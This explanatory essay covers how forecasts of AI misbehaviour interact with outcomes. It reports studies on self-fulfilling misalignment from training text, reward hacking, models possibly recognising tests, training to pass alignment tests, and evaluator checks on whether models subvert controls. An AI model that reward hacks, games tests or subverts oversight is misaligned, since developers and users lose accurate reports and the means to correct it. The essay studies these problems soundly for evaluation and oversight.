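The decision to shelve the model implies a forecast that if OpenAI released it in October, it would exceed its authority or mislead users too often. The test results support this forecast, but the model had no users in October whose conversations could confirm or refute it. If OpenAI repairs the model and releases it later, the observed rates will describe the repaired version.

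One untested forecast matters little, but a policy of stopping releases because of forecasts distorts an evaluator's whole record. Suppose she assesses 100 models, of which 80 show behaviour B 10 times per 100,000 replies and 20 show it 40 times. She identifies the correct rate for 90% of the models in each group, and developers release only the models to which she gives the lower rate.

| | Released | Withheld |
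|---|---|---|
| Models with a rate of 10 | 72 | 8 |
| Models with a rate of 40 | 2 | 18 |

Her forecasts are correct for 72 of the 74 released models, so her visible success rate is 97%. All eight of her false alarms are among the withheld models and make up 31% of them, so a developer who looks only at deployments will never find one. Fybish and Susnjak note that banks have the same difficulty because they collect repayment data only on the loans they approve.

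### Text that later models learn from

Language models are trained on text that includes safety research, news and fiction about AI. A model trained on many predictions that AI systems will deceive people might learn to do so itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. A published forecast could affect later models in this way, but it could affect the model it describes only if the developer trained that model further.

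Researchers at Anthropic reported an early experiment in January 2025. They trained a model on documents about a supposed tendency of the company's Claude models to "reward hack", or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The documents discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it, so they resembled forecasts more than examples. They could make reward hacking more or less common, depending on their content. The usual further training removed the most severe behaviour.

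In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch so they could control everything the models read about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, and read about 550 billion tokens of text. One version read ordinary web text, and another read web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems chose misaligned actions for one version and aligned actions for the other.

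The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make that successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

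| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI had a small effect, and only on the situations they covered. With an average of 2,780 such documents per question, the model may have learned little more than how AI systems act in those stories. The documents about aligned AI had a far larger effect, which spread to other questions.

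Filtering also reduced misaligned choices on both sets, which is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter replaced about 9% of the documents in the main training stage, including general discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had probably not learned the considerations behind deceptive behaviour, so it may not have identified the reasons to choose the misaligned action.

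Companies train models further before releasing them, to make them helpful and safe. After a simple version of this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what a self-fulfilling prophecy would produce. But some versions given the documents about misaligned AI only late in training remained worse. The researchers acknowledge that the models were small, that each version had only one training run, and that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting as an agent.

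OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 follow-up on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained a model already pretrained on general text on 230,000 of the same documents, either aligned or misaligned. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training that might hide the effect. On questions like those in the original study, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in that study. In realistic chat tests, the two kinds of document mostly led to similar results, and both models did as well as or better than one trained on neither. In agent tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

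OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour may help a model learn what to avoid when it is trained further, but it has not tested this explanation. It also warns that the documents might have made the models better at recognising tests. The experiment used only one kind of document, and more documents or earlier exposure might have had a larger effect.

Models that learn to reward hack sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. This training did not prevent the misbehaviour. A model therefore doesn't necessarily adopt the attitude towards a behaviour that its training documents express.

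These experiments give an evaluator little reason to withhold a forecast. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about misaligned AI and found a six-point increase on matching questions. A 10,000-token report would have to appear 550,000 times to supply as much text. A large body of writing might have more influence than any one report, but the evidence that it makes released models misbehave is still weak.

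### A model that reads its own forecast

A forecast could have a more immediate effect if an agent finds it while searching the web or a developer includes it in a model's standing instructions. An agent that reads "this model often lies about its test results" might take more care to report them accurately, or it might treat the sentence as a description of how it is supposed to behave. One sentence can make a large difference, as peralice found when a line about a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's rate of forbidden shortcuts.

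The evaluator can measure this effect by running the same tasks with and without her forecast in the model's input. If deployed agents are likely to read the forecast, her 3,000 tests without it came from the wrong distribution. Tests that include the forecast must use the number she will publish, but that number may depend on the results of those tests.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

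The evaluator can sometimes resolve this circularity by finding a fixed point, a forecast that is still correct after its own effect on the outcome. Suppose that a model would show B 40 times per 100,000 replies if nobody intervened, and that the developer does more repair work when the forecast is worse. If the evaluator publishes a forecast of p, the rate becomes

r(p) = 40 − 0.6p.

Publishing a forecast of 40 leads to a rate of 16. Publishing 16 would also be wrong, because the developer would then do less repair work and the rate would be 30.4. A published forecast p comes true only if p = 40 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 40 and p = 25. At that forecast, the developer does a moderate amount of repair work, which reduces the rate to 25.

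She might also find this number by trial and error. If a series of similar models followed the same formula, and she always published the rate observed for the previous model, her forecasts would be 40, 16, 30.4, 21.8, 26.9, 23.8 and so on. The errors shrink by 40% each time, and the forecasts approach 25. This works only because the developer's response is mild. If the rate were 40 − 1.2p, or zero where the formula gives a negative number, her forecasts would alternate between 40 and 0 for ever, although a forecast of about 18.2 would be right. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeatedly retraining a predictor on the outcomes it has influenced leads to a stable predictor if the influence is weak enough and the measure of error is suitable, but may not otherwise.

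To calculate the fixed point, the evaluator has to know how the developer responds as well as how the model behaves. If the true formula were 40 − 0.8p, her forecast of 25 would lead to a rate of 20. She could know everything about the model and still be wrong because she misjudged how many engineers the developer would assign to B. Even if 25 were accurate, publishing 40 would be better for users, because it would leave them with nine fewer instances of B per 100,000 replies.

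### When no single number is right

Now suppose the developer removes B completely whenever the forecast exceeds 20, and otherwise changes nothing. The rate is then 40 if the evaluator publishes 20 or less, and zero if she publishes anything higher. Every number she could publish is wrong, and she can work this out in advance. She could publish a range from 0 to 40, which would certainly contain the true rate, but the developer would learn almost nothing from it.

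The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people's reactions to a forecast could change the outcome. In 1954, Herbert Simon answered a similar worry about elections, where a published poll may attract voters to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind. The same year, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered it for social events such as price changes. They showed that a correct public forecast exists if the forecast and the outcome both stay within fixed limits and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

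To prove this for a single rate, let the rate and the forecast both lie between 0 and 100, and consider r(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. At a forecast of 0, this difference can't be negative, because the rate can't be lower than 0. At a forecast of 100, it can't be positive, because the rate can't be higher than 100. If r(p) is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero at some forecast from 0 to 100, and that forecast is correct. The argument fails for the developer with the threshold because the rate jumps from 40 to 0 as the forecast passes 20, so the difference jumps from 20 to about −20.

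Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 work proved such forecasts exist but gave no efficient way to find them, and that jumps are common in practice. For example, school counsellors may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed level. A decision to release or withhold a model is also a jump.

An evaluator who is unsure of the developer's threshold may still find a fixed point, but only for the rate she expects. If she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 15 and 25, her expected rate after publishing a forecast p in that range is 100 − 4p, which equals the forecast when p is 20. The actual rate will still be either 40 or 0, so her forecast will be off by 20 even though it matches the average over the thresholds she considers possible.

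### Stable forecasts and accurate ones

Even when a forecast allows for its own effect, a different forecast might have led to smaller errors. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a predictor that affects outcomes. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when people use predictor θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, or penalty for error, that θ incurs on case z. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on the cases that arise from its own use:

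PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

A predictor is performatively optimal if no other has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the cases that arose from its use, no other predictor would have a lower average loss. Checking for optimality requires considering how the cases would have changed under every alternative, whereas checking for stability holds them fixed.

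In one of their examples, the probability that a coin lands heads moves towards the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% if the predictor says 50%, and rises by one percentage point for every five points the forecast rises above 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.1875. If the predictor says 83.3% instead, the forecast is too high, because the coin lands heads only 76.7% of the time, but the average squared error falls to 0.1833. This exaggerated forecast minimises the average squared error because it pushes the chance of heads further from 50%, which makes the coin slightly easier to predict.

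*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. It adds that one can check stability by examining a single deployment, but checking optimality requires information about deployments that never took place. An evaluator can therefore find nothing in her data that favours a different method, even though a different method would have produced better data.

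*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs cases in which the only stable predictor has the highest performative risk of any predictor. It compares a stable predictor to a person in an online echo chamber, who hears her opinions confirmed but can't tell whether they would seem reasonable elsewhere.

### Calibrated forecasts without insight

The evaluator could get around a jump like the developer's threshold by choosing her forecast at random, publishing 20 with a probability of about 51% and 21 otherwise. When she publishes 20, the rate is 40, and when she publishes 21, it is zero. Over many releases, her forecasts and the observed rates would both average about 20.5, but each forecast would be wrong by 20 or 21.

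Perdomo proves a much more general result. A randomised method can always produce forecasts that are calibrated to any desired accuracy, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits and the forecast affects only the outcome, not the other facts the forecaster relies on. This holds even if the outcome jumps any number of times as the forecast changes. The forecasts can also pass many other tests at once, such as calibration within particular groups of cases, provided that each test treats almost identical forecasts almost identically. A test that separated the evaluator's forecasts of 20 from her forecasts of 21 would not meet this condition, and it would show that both were badly wrong.

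Perdomo also shows how to find such forecasts. One suitable algorithm records its earlier errors. Before each forecast, it looks for a number at which the errors from similar cases and similar forecasts cancel out, and if it finds none, it forecasts 0 or 1. After many rounds, a random choice among the rules the algorithm used gives the final forecaster. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds make it about ten times smaller. The guarantee holds even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

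The algorithm doesn't need a theory of why outcomes occur, and its forecasts may be useless. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and very slightly more is calibrated, but her average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for someone who forecasts 50% for every toss of a fair coin. Her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If she had always forecast 100%, the event would have occurred 99% of the time, and her average squared error would have been 0.01.

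Anna, who gave every request the same 10% chance of producing B, was also calibrated and uninformative, but she had no effect on the model. In Perdomo's example, the forecaster causes the uncertainty she reports. Someone who saw only her record would think the event was inherently random and that she had measured its probability correctly. So when forecasts affect outcomes, good calibration is no longer evidence that a forecaster understands the system. Correct forecasts of what would happen if she published different numbers would be better evidence.

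An evaluator is unlikely to achieve this kind of calibration by accident, because the method needs many rounds of forecasts and results, and she may see only a few releases a year. The concern is more realistic for software that forecasts millions of individual replies and learns from each outcome.

### Systems that do the opposite

The developer with a threshold acts almost like someone determined to prove the evaluator wrong. An AI system could do this directly. Suppose an agent is told to read a forecast of whether it will choose A or B, and then to choose the other. No forecast it reads can come true, because it always does the opposite and there is no middle response. If it could instead choose A with probability 1 − p after reading that it would choose A with probability p, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

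Defying a prediction doesn't require free will or even intelligence. A few lines of code could read a prediction and do the opposite. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Jenann Ismael calls such machines counterpredictive devices and discusses what they imply for Laplace's idea of an intelligence that knows every law of nature and the position of every particle, and can calculate the whole future. A counterpredictive device can be completely deterministic, but an intelligence that belongs to the same world and has to announce its prediction to the device can't announce a true one. Knowing more about the device wouldn't help, because the announcement is one of the causes of what the device does.

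The evaluator can't truthfully announce to the agent what it will do, but she can still know it if she keeps her forecast from the agent. She can show it a note saying "A", write her real forecast, "B", in a private file, and be right every time. She can also tell the developer her real forecast, as long as neither the agent nor anyone who might change it acts on what she says.

Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that keeping a prediction secret would not always prevent someone from defeating it. A person who wants above all to avoid doing what a predictor expects, and who has all the predictor's information and reasoning ability, can work out the secret prediction and do something else. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if every action has a cause.

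David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that both people could have enough time to finish their calculations. For any given person there may be a predictor with enough time to predict him, and for any given predictor there may be a person with enough time to reproduce her prediction, but it doesn't follow that both people in a single pair can have enough time. If the predictor works by following the other person's reasoning to the end, she can't finish before he does, and he can't finish until he has reproduced her whole calculation. They can't both finish, so the example doesn't show that a predictor with enough time and information would fail.

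The reply applies to an evaluator who runs a copy of an agent to see what it will do. If the agent tries to simulate the evaluator, its copy does the same, and the simulated evaluator has to run another copy, and so on. With limited computing time, one of them has to stop simulating early. If the agent stops first and acts on a guess, the evaluator can see this in the copy and predict the agent's choice. If she stops first, perhaps because she relies on a simple rule such as "it usually chooses A", the agent may be able to reproduce the rule and choose something else. Keeping a forecast secret therefore protects it only if the system can't easily work it out.

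### Forecasting each option separately

When the developer is the one responding to the forecast, the evaluator can usually avoid the circularity by publishing conditional forecasts. In the threshold example, she could write that B will occur 40 times per 100,000 replies if the developer releases the model unchanged, and not at all if the developer repairs it first. Both forecasts can be true whatever the developer decides, though people can check only the one whose condition is met.

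Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest the same remedy for the bank whose high interest rates cause defaults. The bank could forecast the risk of default at each interest rate. They consider it harder to deal with customers who change their financial behaviour because they know about the predictor. An evaluator faces a similar problem if she publishes a way of producing B, because some users may try it, which would raise the rate for the unchanged model. She should then forecast the rate on the condition that the developer releases the model unchanged and the report is public.

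As in the earlier example of models with safeguards, the forecast must also be about what the developer's action would cause, not what it would indicate. Perdomo and colleagues build this requirement into D(θ), which they compare to the result of an intervention that sets the predictor to θ.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score. Under one reading of "if" used in logic, "if OpenAI releases the model in October, it will mislead users" is automatically true if OpenAI doesn't release the model in October. An evaluator could then improve her record by making alarming forecasts about models that nobody will release. The usual alternative is to void a forecast when its condition isn't met, as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a match is cancelled. This is fair to the evaluator, but only forecasts about options that developers chose are scored, so her false alarms about the options they rejected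 remain hidden.

Developers could sometimes fill the gap by leaving some faults unrepaired at random. Suppose that a model has a harmless fault, such as asking for needless confirmation, and the developer leaves a randomly chosen 5% of users with the unrepaired version. Their conversations would directly test the forecast for the unchanged model. The developer could instead randomize whole releases, giving each a 5% chance of going out unchanged. If the evaluator then multiplies the scores of the unchanged releases by 20, their total will on average equal the total if every release had gone out unchanged. But among 40 releases, only about two would go out unchanged, so the result would depend heavily on luck.

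No responsible developer would decide by lottery whether to release a model that might help people make chlorine gas, so for serious risks the evaluator has to rely on indirect checks. If the developer releases a repaired version, she can replay its users' conversations with the unrepaired one and compare the rate of B with her forecast. The conversations are recent and real, although users might have replied differently to the unrepaired version. If the developer releases nothing, as with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, she can only replay conversations that people had with other models. This check compares one simulation with another, and in OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4 the simulation caused most of the large errors.

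## Predicting a system and making it behave as predicted

An evaluator who publishes a forecast can influence a model only through other people's reactions, whereas a developer can change the model herself. Suppose a developer says, "The model will refuse requests for instructions on making chlorine gas." She finds that it answers 8% of them, so she trains it until it refuses every one she tries. Her statement has come true, but it may have been a plan rather than a prediction.

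### The shopping list

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the list made by a detective who follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. Suppose "butter" is on both lists but the basket contains margarine. The detective should correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A forecast is like the detective's list, and an intention is like the shopper's.

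Anscombe distinguishes predictions from expressions of intention by asking "Why?" If someone asks the evaluator why the model will refuse, she describes her tests. The developer may answer that the instructions could get somebody killed. This is a reason to make the model refuse, but it isn't evidence that the model will.

They also respond differently to failure. If the model answers the next request, the evaluator should change her forecast, and the developer should change the model. Anscombe borrowed a remark from Theophrastus that in cases like the developer's the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment. This distinction doesn't help a customer who relied on the developer's statement. He had to treat it as a forecast, whatever she meant by it, so the developer should be able to support it with evidence as well as good intentions.

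### Beliefs that make themselves true

Believing something can make it true. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give an example from the philosopher Rae Langton, in which a card in a box is whatever colour you believe it to be. Suppose you believe it is blue. Your belief is safe, because it could not easily have been false, and sensitive, because you would not have believed the card was blue if it had been red. Your method is also perfectly reliable. Yet when you formed the belief, you had no more evidence for blue than for red.

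Langton worries that it may be impossible to form such a belief while knowing that the colour depends on it. Langton also worries that forming one may be wrong even if it is possible, because here the world fits the belief, when it should be the other way round.

David Velleman thinks these beliefs are legitimate and an ordinary part of making decisions. On his view, an expectation that guarantees its own truth is its own evidence. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, explains the odd consequence that a person can correctly affirm any one of several incompatible claims. A diner can say "I'll have the soup" or "I'll have the salad" and be right either way.

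Critics object that the diner has the evidence only once he believes that he will have the soup, so he had none when he formed the belief. He could be sure in advance that his belief would be true, whatever it was, but this gave him no reason to think that he would have soup. The waiter, by contrast, hears the order, knows that diners usually get what they order, and infers that this one will have soup.

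### Knowing what one will do

Paul Grice argued in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971) that someone who intends to do something must believe he will do it. In his example, a man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, but adds that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man should have said he intended to go if he was free.

This creates a problem about evidence. If deciding to go entitles the man to believe that he will go, he seems allowed to believe something because he wants it to be true. Grice avoided this by treating the belief as an inference. The man is aware of willing himself to go and believes that his willing will have its usual effect, so he concludes that he will go. According to Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Grice holds that intending involves such a belief, whereas Velleman identifies the intention with the belief itself.

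Velleman adds that a desire for the outcome must motivate the belief. Otherwise his theory would imply that an insomniac intends to stay awake if he believes he won't sleep and knows that this belief is keeping him awake. Similarly, if an evaluator announces that nobody can repair B and the engineers give up as a result, she has helped to make her belief true without intending to.

Requiring a desire makes the charge of wishful thinking harder to avoid. *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, a dissertation, accepts that believing whatever would be best if true looks like wishful thinking, but defends it in cases where the belief would make itself true. This defence does not cover a gambler who believes he will win, because his belief does not affect the dice.

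Many real cases lie between the diner and the gambler. Someone may sincerely decide to stop smoking while knowing that most people who try will fail. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić regards such decisions and promises as the best case against evidentialism, the view that a person's evidence determines what she should believe. Even if the smoker is entitled to believe that she will succeed, her insurance company should go by the success rate. Similarly, if a developer has failed twice to eliminate B and vows to succeed, her determination may help, but other people should base their forecasts on how often such efforts work.

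### When another system has to do it

The developer is like a shopper who gives his list to somebody else, since it is the model that refuses the requests. Grice's inference shows that she may know from her decision that she will train the model. But she needs ordinary evidence that the training will make it refuse, because wanting it to refuse doesn't make the training more effective. If she is 95% sure of carrying out the training, and similar training worked on 16 of 20 earlier models, the chance that she carries it out and it works is about 76%.

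She can improve the odds by checking the result and trying again. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts worked would be 99.2%. An evaluator who can only watch can't improve the odds this way.

Control can also make behaviour easier for everyone to predict. The temperature of a room with a thermostat is easier to forecast than the temperature outside. Similarly, if a developer removes an agent's permission to delete files, and the permission system works, anyone can forecast that the agent won't delete any, even without knowing what it would try to do.

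Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model shows B 40 times per 100,000 replies, but she could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the true rate is between 4 and 400. If a filter stops 99% of instances, between 0.04 and 4 remain. She can now say with confidence that users will see B fewer than 10 times per 100,000 replies, even though she is no better at predicting the model itself. This is a good reason for developers to prefer systems they can constrain. But the forecast now depends on the filter, so someone has to test whether it still stops 99% of instances when users are trying to get past it.

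However, a predictable system isn't necessarily a good one. A model that refused every request would be extremely easy to forecast.

### Rewarding accuracy when the forecaster has influence

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what she believes. Squared error is one example. If an event has a 20% chance whatever she says, reporting 20% gives her an expected squared error of 0.16, while reporting 0% gives her 0.20. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster could not influence the event.

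Now suppose that the event is somebody getting a new model to show B in its first week, and that a higher published forecast encourages more people to try. If the forecaster reports a probability p, the chance becomes

q = 0.2 + 0.4p.

Her expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p².

| Report | Resulting chance of B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
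| 20% | 28% | 0.208 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.222 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.400 |

She scores best by reporting 0, although B then has a 20% chance of occurring. The only self-consistent report is one third, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.4p. This report scores worse because publishing it brings the chance of B closer to 50%, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

In this case the dishonest report at least makes B less common, although a developer who believed it might leave out a safeguard. She could also have an incentive to exaggerate, as with the coin that Perdomo and colleagues described. If the chance of B were 0.4 + 0.4p, the honest report would be two thirds, but she would score best by reporting 100%, which would raise the chance of B to 80%.

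### Whether a better scoring rule would help

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem extends beyond squared error. For any strictly proper rule and any probability between 0 and 1, they can construct a situation in which that probability is the only self-consistent report but another report scores better. Under fairly mild mathematical assumptions, a best-scoring report between 0 and 1 almost never equals the chance that results from it.

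They also show that, for a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the gap between the best-scoring report and the resulting chance of the event is at most the strength of the forecaster's influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the example, the limit is 0.4 × 50, or 20 percentage points, which is exactly the gap when she reports 0. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain from misreporting.

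If her influence has a known limit, other rules can make the gap for a yes-or-no event arbitrarily small. For example, the forecaster might receive e⁴⁰ᵖ × (1.025 − p) points if B occurs and e⁴⁰ᵖ × (0.025 − p) if it doesn't. Her best report would then be 35%, and the chance of B would be 34%.

But this rule makes the stakes very uneven. A forecaster without influence would lose about 790 times as much by overstating a chance of two thirds as by overstating a chance of one half by the same amount. A similar rule that reduced the gap to a tenth of a percentage point would raise that ratio to about 10²⁹. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has the same defect. They remark that nobody could realistically pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half.

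With three or more possible outcomes, such as refusing, complying and partly complying, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the forecaster's influence on the outcome is small, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

An AI can also forecast honestly and still have a choice of outcomes. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts how likely a bank run is, and readers react to the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. Squared error gives the same expected score for 10% and 90%, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer 10%, the forecast that would probably save the bank.

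Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome fixed while adjusting an AI's forecast in training, so that the AI gains nothing by changing the outcome. Prediction markets also lead to nearly self-consistent forecasts if each trader has little weight. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, instead adds audits to the theoretical model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

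None of this makes a developer's own record of predictions much more informative. She can announce that B will never occur in her tests and then train the model until it doesn't. A perfect score would show that she controls the test results, and she could achieve it with little understanding of the model.

### Training to the test

Suppose the developer had used 1,000 requests for chlorine gas instructions, and the model answered 80 of them. After training on those requests, it refuses all 1,000. It may have learned to refuse such requests in general, or only these and others worded much like them. Either would produce a perfect result, so the result is no evidence of which it learned.

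The test also becomes worse evidence about other behaviour. Suppose half of all models pass the chlorine test without special training, and 90% of those also refuse to help with nerve agents, compared with 30% of the models that fail. A pass is then evidence that a model will refuse to help with nerve agents. If developers train every failing model to pass and change nothing else, all models pass, but only 60% refuse to help with nerve agents. That was already the average for all models, so a pass no longer helps predict whether a model will refuse.

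Training on one kind of request may improve a model's behaviour on others, as it did when Tice and colleagues trained models on stories about well-behaved AI. They could only find this out by asking questions that the stories didn't cover. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds it hard to tell from AI companies' scores on alignment tests whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests.

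### What a held-out test restores

A held-out test uses requests that the developer kept out of training. If she sets aside 1,000 requests at random and the trained model refuses them all, the rule of three again applies, and the failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.3%.

A held-out test works properly only once. Suppose a model that has learned only the training requests has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer makes up to 20 attempts, adjusting the training after each failure, and every attempt produces such a model, there is about an 88% chance that one of these models will pass, assuming the attempts are independent. She has used the test to choose which model to keep, even though she never trained on the held-out requests.

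Evaluators therefore need requests that the developer has neither seen nor used to choose between models. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes two ways to provide them. MLCommons keeps reserve sets of requests for its AILuminate safety benchmark so that it can replace the ones in use. In a pilot, Google cannot see the evaluator's requests.

The evaluator also needs new requests after each repair. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before a release. If every round uses the same requests, the developer gradually ends up training the model to pass them. The last round of tests does not always happen. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards but could not verify OpenAI's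 repair.

Even testing a system on new requests only supports forecasts about similar requests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about settings that evaluators haven't tested.

An independent evaluator can help with this by choosing different questions. The developer knows what she trained the model to do and is likely to test for the failures she already had in mind. An outsider may think of others, and has less reason to want the model to pass. For instance, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its models did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of a survey with a small sample.

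### What developers have promised outside evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*; it covers training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give the same access. Access to training is valuable because it lets evaluators check whether the developer trained the model on material that resembles the tests.

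The resulting agreements differ considerably. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the terms for Apollo Research at OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's position. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* set out the terms for Apollo Research.

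| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | six people | six people for four months |
| Access | roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | staff whom OpenAI selects |
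| Publication | no veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | own conclusions; OpenAI can redact supporting evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms at Anthropic are closer to what Amodei pledged than Apollo's terms at OpenAI are to what Altman pledged. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

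OpenAI has agreements with three other groups. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and can decide what to investigate. Transluce will look for gaps in those tests. Goodfire will help to debug models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire may improve the models, but it will be helping to produce their behaviour, so someone else should test whether the debugging worked.

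Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting controls, whether tough tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The answers would be useful evidence for forecasting how often a released model will misbehave, but none of them is itself such a forecast.

Independence from the developer is harder to secure than access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But it pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly for its work, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Gyges argues that even METR is too close to Anthropic, citing METR's statement that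 some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. An evaluator who needs the developer's permission for her next assessment has a reason to be careful about what she publishes after this one. Even with employee-like access, she can't be sure her tests are new to the model unless the developer agrees not to train on her requests or has no way of seeing them.
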